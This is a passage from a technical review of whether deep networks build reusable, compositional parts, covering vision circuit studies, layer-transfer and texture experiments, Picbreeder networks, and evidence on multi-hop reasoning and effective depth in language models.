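A car detector in layer 4c is the example closest to the usual account of objects built from parts. It draws on detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer, and responds more strongly when windows are at the top of its patch of the image and wheels are at the bottom. Its response therefore depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence, as we would expect from the compositional argument.

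In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several units that mainly respond to dogs, and no unit is dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition makes a representation more compact but its parts harder to find, so a compact representation doesn't always have clean, reusable parts.

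The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers little of the network. Olah and colleagues describe three circuits closely, in a network with thousands of features, and say they have "only scratched the surface" of a single model. Researchers are also most likely to write about circuits that make sense. Even the curve detectors have many small weights that nobody has explained, and the method of reading weights ignores a nonlinear step between some of the layers. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, but say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

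*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extended the coverage slightly, using a second network to separate features that share units. In one group of branches, successive layers detected animal parts in specific positions, then animal parts in general, and then specific animals.

### Lines and curves in vision transformers

Convolutional networks are built to combine neighbouring pixels first, which may explain why they detect small things before large ones. Vision transformers have much less of this structure. They cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and let every patch exchange information with every other patch from the first layer. If they too build curves from lines, the cause is more likely to be the images or the training than the architecture.

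*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that line detectors at different angles combine into curve detectors in a standard vision transformer, in DINOv2 (which learns without labels) and in CLIP (which learns to match images with captions). The paper also describes combinations that few people would have guessed. In one network, a detector for the bottom of the image and a detector for objects contribute to a detector for background at the bottom of the image. The object detector takes input from a colour detector one layer down.

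*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) is more relevant to reuse. It identifies the connections a vision transformer needs to recognise one category and, separately, those it needs to tell two categories apart. The second set overlaps strongly with the connections for the individual categories, and a large part of it is shared by both categories. The network therefore seems to reuse pathways across tasks instead of having a separate one for each. However, some connections probably help process every image, and these would be shared even if the network had no reusable representations of parts such as wheels or eyes.

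*LSA-PAST* (2026) summarises recent studies as showing that the first four or so layers of a vision transformer mostly extract colour, texture and simple edges. The next four combine these into objects and their parts, and later layers relate objects to one another. Zeiler and Fergus described a similar progression in 2013 in a very different kind of network.

### Moving layers to a new task

If a layer's features are reusable, a layer taken from one network should be useful for another task. Zeiler and Fergus retrained only the final layer of their network on two smaller sets of photographs and beat the best earlier results on both. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well each layer's features transfer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014).

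In "How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (2014), Jason Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. The network trained on B classified 62.5 per cent of new photographs correctly. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as the original B network, the copied features were as useful for B's categories as for A's.

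The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. With seven, only the final layer was left to train, and accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the original. A random split puts similar categories in both halves, such as lions in one and leopards in the other, so the researchers also tried separating man-made objects from natural ones. The drop with seven layers then rose to 25 points. Early features are therefore useful for nearly any photograph, but late ones mainly for related categories.

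When the first layers had random weights, accuracy dropped quickly with one or two such layers and was close to chance with three or more. Yosinski and colleagues caution that their network with three random layers failed to train properly, and that better settings might have helped. Features learned from furniture and vehicles were much better for recognising animals than untrained features. However, Zhang and colleagues later found that a large layer of random filters worked surprisingly well on the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

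In a control experiment, the researchers also copied the first layers of network B into a new network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B's own task. Accuracy fell when the cut was in the middle of the network, especially after the fourth or fifth layer, even though B's original upper layers had worked with the same features. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining one side couldn't recover. This problem caused most of the loss in moving from A to B at these middle layers. The specificity of the features to A was the main cause only at layers six and seven.

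So the middle layers were not self-contained parts that any later layer could easily use. Some later designs may be less fragile, since residual networks often keep working after losing a whole layer.

The finding that best supports the argument came from letting the copied layers continue to learn. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Networks that started with layers from B and trained for just as long didn't improve in the same way, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Examples of some categories had helped with others, as Bengio predicted for features that several tasks share. The gain is small, but the networks already had 645,000 examples of the new task, and borrowed features should help least when examples are plentiful.

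### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

None of this proves that image recognition needs many layers. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained a deep network in the usual way, then trained a shallow network to reproduce the deep network's outputs instead of the original labels. The shallow network became as accurate as some deep models, in some cases with the same number of parameters. Equally shallow networks trained on the labels did worse.

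The experiment separates representation from learning, two steps of the argument that are usually hard to tell apart, and suggests that depth was more useful for learning. If a shallow network of the same size can compute nearly the same function, the deep network's success can't depend on an exponential advantage in representing it. But the shallow network couldn't find that function from the labels. A deep network's outputs are easier to learn from, partly because they contain a score for every category, so they might show that a picture of a truck also looks somewhat like a car.

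But the result has limits for images. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), Gregor Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with much better teachers. They combined the predictions of several of the best deep convolutional networks, used them to label a large set of extra images, and tuned the shallow students carefully. The students had about as many parameters as the teachers, but they needed several convolutional layers to match the teachers' accuracy, though fewer layers in total than the teachers.

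This is better evidence for depth than most comparisons between deep and shallow networks, because it addresses the objection that the shallow network was just harder to train from labels. It isn't conclusive, because a good student could exist even if training failed to find it. The benefit also seems to depend on combining depth with convolution. Among the fully connected networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, two extra hidden layers raised accuracy by only about two points.

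### Patches without an arrangement

A car detector that expects windows above wheels uses both parts and their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images using the parts alone. They modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, to create BagNet, which processed small patches of the image separately and then combined the evidence from all of them without using their positions.

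BagNet's top five predictions included the right category for 87.6 per cent of images when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each covering about 2 per cent of a standard 224 by 224 pixel image. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet.

BagNet is compatible with the idea of a hierarchy, because it still uses many layers to analyse each patch, and a patch of that size can contain an eye or part of a wheel. But it classifies ImageNet images fairly well without combining these parts into a whole, by adding up the evidence for each category from every patch. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network represents objects as arrangements of parts. Brendel and Bethge go further and suggest that ordinary deep networks improved on older methods mostly through better tuning of a similar strategy. BagNet's results alone can't establish that, since a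 network with access to the arrangement of parts may well use it.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) also challenged the edges-parts-objects story in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent. People usually go by shape. The same kind of network learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so its design did not prevent it from doing so.

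*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the experiment that led many people to conclude that convolutional networks see little but texture. The "texture" in the images often included colours and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, so the images contained much more texture than shape. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

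Their own test removed one kind of information at a time. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories and showed them briefly to 20 people and to a range of networks. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. They smoothed the image to reduce texture, and converted it to grey to remove colour. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept:

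| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

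The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced and nearly three quarters when 36 tiles were shuffled. It depended mostly on local shape, meaning the form of parts about the size of a tile or somewhat larger. With better training, the same network kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when 36 tiles were shuffled. The vision transformer's results were similar to the well-trained ResNet-50's, and CLIP's were the closest to people's.

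The first column may be the most interesting for the compositional argument. With nine tiles of about 75 pixels each, parts such as a head or a wheel often stay whole but end up in the wrong places. People still recognised nearly everything, and so did the better networks. The parts are usually enough to identify broad categories like these. This fits a hierarchy that is deep up to the level of parts and quite simple above it, which would also explain why BagNet does so well.

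However, the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence, and these may contain unusually clear parts. They also acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture, that shuffling creates artificial edges, and that modern training methods sometimes alter images in ways that resemble shuffling. Networks they trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The features a network builds seem to depend a good deal on which ones are useful for its task.

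### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest objection to inferring reusable parts from good performance. It compares pairs of networks that compute practically the same function, and finds reusable parts in only one network in each pair.

Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel produces a picture too, so one can see everything the network computes before its output.

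The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and a program mutated and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over many generations. No one set a target in advance. One line of descent led to a skull, another to a butterfly and a third to an apple.

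Kumar and colleagues made the second network by converting the skull network into an ordinary layered one, replacing its weights with random numbers, and using gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original network's.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns were irregular. Its layers computed each side of the skull more or less separately, and the two sides matched only in the output layer.

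This kind of symmetry is easy to build. Some units apply the function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which gives 0.56 for both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later unit that depends on the horizontal position only through this value has the same output on both sides. The function folds the picture in half, as a tent map folds an interval, so the rest of the network has to compute only one side. The trained network had the same functions available but didn't use them this way.

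The difference showed in the images when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the pictures and broke their symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because they contain several separate copies of one concept, and entangled, because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They call the ideal a unified factored representation, which has one copy of each concept and keeps different concepts apart. Keeping concepts apart resembles an older goal in machine learning, disentangled representations, in which each internal variable stands for one property.

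An orderly representation spread over many units could look messy when each unit is examined separately. To test whether this explained the trained network's apparent disorder, the researchers displayed the main directions of variation in each layer instead. The result was slightly more orderly but nowhere near as clear as the bred network. Changing the weights in random directions gave the same contrast as before, and standard networks made only of ReLUs were fractured too.

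The experiment shows that performance alone isn't enough to tell whether a network reuses its parts. The pictures cover every input the networks were trained on, so a network with either kind of structure could score perfectly on all of them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree on every observation and still disagree after an intervention. Telling the structures apart requires changing the weights, looking inside the network, or training it on something new.

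The comparison between the bred and trained networks is weaker evidence about generalisation. Every pixel was in the training data, so the networks could not be compared on new inputs. The orderly, bred network did produce more sensible new pictures when its weights changed, but breeding may have selected for this ability, since visitors kept choosing among mutated versions of earlier pictures and the trained network went through no such selection.

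The experiment also doesn't show that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same breeding program, given a fixed target picture instead of human choices, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. They suspect that aiming directly at one target matters more than the training method. Symmetry appeared in the skull picture's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later pictures inherited it.

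Follow-up work supports a less pessimistic reading. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent does find compositional solutions to such tasks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, and most changes to its weights still gave recognisable skulls, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the orderly kind of representation to less forgetting when a network trains on something else, though it too relies on Picbreeder networks.

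It remains uncertain how far this applies to large networks. A network trained on one picture gains little by learning that skulls are symmetrical, but one trained on millions of photographs might save a lot of capacity by storing a shared feature once. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible, and suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, then many more. The circuits in InceptionV1 suggest that real image networks reuse some features and duplicate others. Its curve detectors feed many later features, but it also has separate, mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which merge only after several layers. Olah and colleagues admire this as a sophisticated way to recognise a head from any angle, though it is also a mild fracture by Kumar and colleagues' standard.

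Their evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but failed when they asked for the same thing on an ape. They take this as a sign that the model has separate procedures for the two cases. That may be right, but the model had probably seen far fewer pictures of ape hands and might just draw them badly. The skull experiment is a reason for caution, because it shows how little a network's drawings reveal about its structure.

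## What language models compute across their layers

A correct answer from a language model shows as little about its internal structure as the skull picture did. A model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may have first identified the state and then used that intermediate result to find the capital, or it may have memorised the answer from similar sentences without this intermediate step.

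A language model produces text one token at a time, with one pass through the transformer's layers for each new token. For every token in the text so far, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and the feed-forward network processes what the vector already contains. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

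A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass. Reuse in the strict sense is easy because many later tokens can use the same vector.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known evidence of composition within one pass comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and traced how the model arrived at "Austin".

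A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. It computes nearly the same outputs using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many have a clear meaning, such as a particular word or a step in a plan. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method, which works like this for a single prompt:

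1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
2. Run the replacement with the same attention patterns, adding a correction wherever its values differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and drop those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, for example all those that concern Texas.

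The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one answer and the influences between them. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the "Texas" and capital-naming features activate features that make the model more likely to say "Austin".

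The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

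The swap shows that the second step works on whichever state it receives, and this makes composition compact. Suppose a model knows 1,000 cities and ten facts about each of the 50 states, such as its capital, flower and motto. Storing all ten facts separately for every city takes 10,000 entries, while storing each city's state once and each state's facts once takes 1,500.

The researchers acknowledge limits to this evidence. The model used a shortcut to the answer as well as the two-step path. Their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were the successes. They also treated the attention patterns as given when building the graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain those patterns.

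In another of their examples, the model computes an intermediate result well before it needs it. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", this affected the last word, but only if they did it at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

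Other researchers have found the Dallas mechanism in different models. *ADAG* (2026) reports that manual work on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B revealed very similar circuitry. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the test in Google's Gemma 3 4B with questions about 25 states, using tools that translate a vector inside the model into the words it most resembles. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" is readable from layer 6. "Texas" appears at the last token of the prompt at layer 23, three layers before "Austin". Replacing "Texas" with "California" again produces "Sacramento".

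*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the same order in a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. When the model was given short chains of equations in which each value depends on the one before, the intermediate values formed in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

### The compositionality gap

These examples show that models can compose facts, but not how often they do. In a 2023 paper, Ofir Press and colleagues measured this with the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly on their own. They found that larger GPT-3 models answered more of the individual parts correctly, but the gap did not shrink.

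*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models can fail to combine facts they know. The paper used questions that chain together two, three or four facts, where each fact the model has to look up is a hop, and sorted each model's answers by whether it knew all the separate facts. When Llama 3 8B knew them all, it still got 41 per cent of the two-hop questions wrong, and 59 per cent of both the three-hop and four-hop questions. The older GPT-J, with six billion parameters, failed on 56, 73 and 81 per cent respectively.

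Much larger models also often fail to combine facts they know when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models under this condition on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, counting a question only if the model knew every fact in it. Large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions like this one, and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops.

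The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. The researchers gave every person and thing an invented name, so the models could not rely on recalled facts, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. Accuracy also fell here with more hops. The best model, from the Kimi family, answered 81 per cent of questions correctly with four hops and 29 per cent with six.

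The models therefore have enough layers for two or three lookups in a row. Something about facts stored in the weights makes them harder to combine than facts in the prompt.

Models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The two-connection task is probably harder because the model has several neighbours to follow and must exclude any point that is also a direct neighbour.

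### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

If a model works through a chain of facts one at a time, each intermediate answer should appear in an earlier layer than the next. Liu and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from inside the model into a placeholder in a different prompt and checking what the model wrote. If it wrote "Texas", for example, the vector contained information about Texas.

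They applied the test to questions the models had answered correctly. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each item became readable in Llama 3 8B. It shows the intermediate answers at the name the question starts from and the final answer at the last token.

| Hops | First intermediate answer | Second | Third | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | – | – | 10.1 |
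| 3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | – | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, such as the Dallas example, the intermediate answer becomes readable before the final answer, as expected. With four hops, the final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate answer, so the model can't have derived it entirely by going through the chain. This order persisted when the researchers filtered out unreliable readings from the early layers, and it became more common as the number of hops increased.

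The proposed explanation is that early layers recall many facts loosely associated with the words in the question, including possible answers, and later attention layers select among them. Disturbing the early vectors lowered the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the model uses this early recall. The effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer chains.

Early recall can also make a model look better at composition than it is. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer correctly without knowing her birth year. They therefore exclude questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the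 training text. A test without this precaution may partly measure such associations.

### Facts stored too early in the network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for why models fail to combine facts they know. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, each linking one symbol to another through a relation. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some facts, here called practised facts, also appeared in two-hop questions.

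The model first memorised its training questions. Much later, it learned to answer new two-hop questions made from practised facts, reaching perfect accuracy on them. It then improved on questions where only the second fact was practised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, even though the model could recall that fact perfectly when asked for it alone.

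The reason seems to be where the model stores its facts. The lower layers find the answer to the first hop by layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output word. The upper layers therefore never learn the fact they need for the second hop.

Two experiments support this account. For individual facts, a single matrix could convert the values at layer 5 almost perfectly into the final ones, but not for two-hop questions, which require more computation in the upper layers. Further training that taught the upper layers the unpractised facts, using internal vectors instead of words as input, greatly improved accuracy on the questions the model had previously got wrong.

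Sharing weights between the bottom four layers and the top four also solved the problem. The model then passed the intermediate answer through the same layers that stored the facts, and it generalised to all the types of two-hop question.

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so a higher layer can't look up a fact stored in a lower layer's weights. The model may therefore have to store "the capital of Texas is Austin" twice to use it both as a direct answer and as the second step of a chain. This qualifies the claim that depth makes a network compact, because later layers can reuse a value computed earlier but can't automatically apply an earlier layer's procedure to it.

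Claude 3.5 Haiku may be able to answer the Dallas question because ordinary text gives a model many chances to practise using facts about Texas as the second step of an inference. Consistent with this, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts, failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

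### The simplest question after a trillion words

If models need practice to compose facts, the amount of practice that ordinary text provides matters. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. The test gave the birth years of three people, then said that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group.

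Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 per cent, and every model except the largest transformers stayed within five percentage points of that. Transformers with eight billion parameters reached about 50 per cent, as a model would if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

The models could read the statements, since each of them answered correctly at least 99 per cent of the time when the text gave the requested birth year directly. Small networks can also do the task in principle. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to follow chains of links when the training data contained many of them. He concludes that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", which is close to the objection to step 4 of the compositional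 argument.

Differences in scale and training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the perfect two-hop scores that Detkov and colleagues found with facts in the prompt. Their three models are far larger, and Allen-Zhu tested his straight after pretraining on web text, before any training on instructions or reasoning. Together, the results suggest that the ability appears late and depends on scale, further training or both. They also suggest that a model can train on text full of composed facts without learning to compose them efficiently.

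### Frontier models without written reasoning

The most capable commercial models answer two-hop questions from memory much better than older ones did. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) made models answer immediately, without writing any steps. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose the questions so that the two facts were unlikely to appear together and so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

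| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 per cent. The added numbers contain no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, without adding layers.

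Greenblatt couldn't completely switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated the scores.

A bet about this ability shows how much harder one extra step can make a question. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao asked whether, by 2026, models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Leonhard Euler's age at death without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got this right 128 times out of 128. In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 never was. The easier question lets the model recall two facts in parallel and add them, while the harder one needs another lookup after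 the addition.

Language models can therefore compose steps within a single pass, and they have become considerably better at it, but in these tests they managed only two or three steps from memory. Large models have many more layers than that, which raises the question of what the other layers do.

### Skipping, erasing and mapping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) considered two ways that deeper models might use their extra layers. They might combine more intermediate results into computations that a shallower model can't perform, or they might spread the same computation over more layers. Either could explain why deeper models generally score better on standard tests.

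They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. They measured how much each layer changes the residual stream vector relative to the vector's size. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Most layers in the first half partly cancelled what the vector already contained, while those in the second half mostly reinforced it.

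Researchers skipped one layer at a time, leaving the residual stream unchanged there, and measured how the contributions of later layers changed to see which layers depend on one another. Skipping a layer in the first half often had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them but still changed the output. The second half therefore seems to make many fairly independent adjustments to the next word's probability.

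They then skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half again made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. This is some of the most direct evidence about reuse in language models, and it shows that the intermediate results later tokens use come mainly from the first half of the network.

Another test, residual erasure, shows how long the model uses the information held at one token. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced that token's vector with an average vector that contains no information about the question. If the answer changed, later layers were still using the erased information. A model that solves an arithmetic problem in stages should be able to wait until later layers to use the numbers for the last stage. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network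 and hardly at all after that. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question.

This test shows only when the model reads each number, so the model could still collect all the numbers at the last token and then combine them in stages. But the skipping experiments make a long chain of stages in the second half of the model unlikely, because the layers there depend so little on each other.

The researchers also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples for each level, they found that the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in a question.

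Finally, they compared two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 48 layers and 14 billion. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a matrix that predicts the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, middle with middle for example, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computations, its later layers should have had no good match in the smaller model.

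A good match means that two vectors contain mostly the same information, but an important new intermediate result could occupy a small part of the larger model's vector and barely affect the overall error. The comparison is therefore good evidence about most of the computation, and weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new.

### Effective depth

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. One of their definitions of effective depth is the layer at which the network switches from partly cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it. They compared tasks of increasing difficulty: completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME). They also tested versions of the models trained to write long chains of thought.

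| Parameters (billions) | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME | AIME, model trained on long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| 7 | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| 14 | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 46 |

The switch comes later in deeper models, but at a similar relative depth, roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the way through. Models use slightly more layers for school mathematics than for everyday descriptions, but no more for competition mathematics than for school mathematics. Training on long reasoning makes no consistent difference, so the improvement it brings probably comes from the extra text the model writes rather than deeper computation for each token.

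The number of layers that look idle depends heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues also turned each layer's vector directly into word probabilities, as if the network ended there, and checked when these began to resemble the final ones. This usually happens after 75 to 97 per cent of the layers, and can happen as late as layer 61 of 64 in the largest model. They describe their measures as somewhat unstable. The finding that relative depth changes little with size or difficulty looks more reliable than any estimate of the fraction of layers wasted.

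### Three ways to use many layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways in which extra layers could improve a language model:

- **Compositional assembly.** Each layer builds more abstract features from those below, as in the classic argument for depth.
- **Procedural assembly.** The layers move the vector along a smooth path in small steps, and more layers allow smaller, more accurate steps.
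- **Ensemble averaging.** Many layers do roughly the same job with different errors, which partly cancel when the network adds up their outputs.

The idea of ensemble averaging goes back to a 2016 paper on residual networks for images by Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie. In a residual network, information can pass through each layer or go around it, so a network of 32 layers has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible paths. Only one path goes through every layer, and about 95 per cent go through between 11 and 21. Veit and his co-authors argued that a residual network behaves like a large collection of shallower networks, and that this explains why removing one layer often does little harm. In a network of 110 layers, they found most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

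The path count is only an analogy for how the network computes, because a nonlinear layer doesn't process the contributions of different paths separately. Liu and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how far each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia, a family of open language models. The first and last layers turn it by large angles, while the layers between them turn it by small, similar angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turns it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

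Compositional assembly predicts a different pattern. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, the representations of simple inputs should stop changing early, and deeper models should start with much the same layers as shallower ones and then add new ones. The changes from one layer to the next also point in nearly unrelated directions, which counts against a smooth path.

The other evidence concerns the loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a large amount of text. The researchers assumed that the loss divides into separate parts:

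loss = A/(width)^a + B/(number of layers)^b + C/(training tokens)^c + a constant

They fitted this formula to around 200 results from Chinchilla, a study in which DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes. The exponent for the number of layers was b = 1.2, with an error of 0.3. At that value, doubling the number of layers cuts the part of the loss that depends on depth by 56 per cent.

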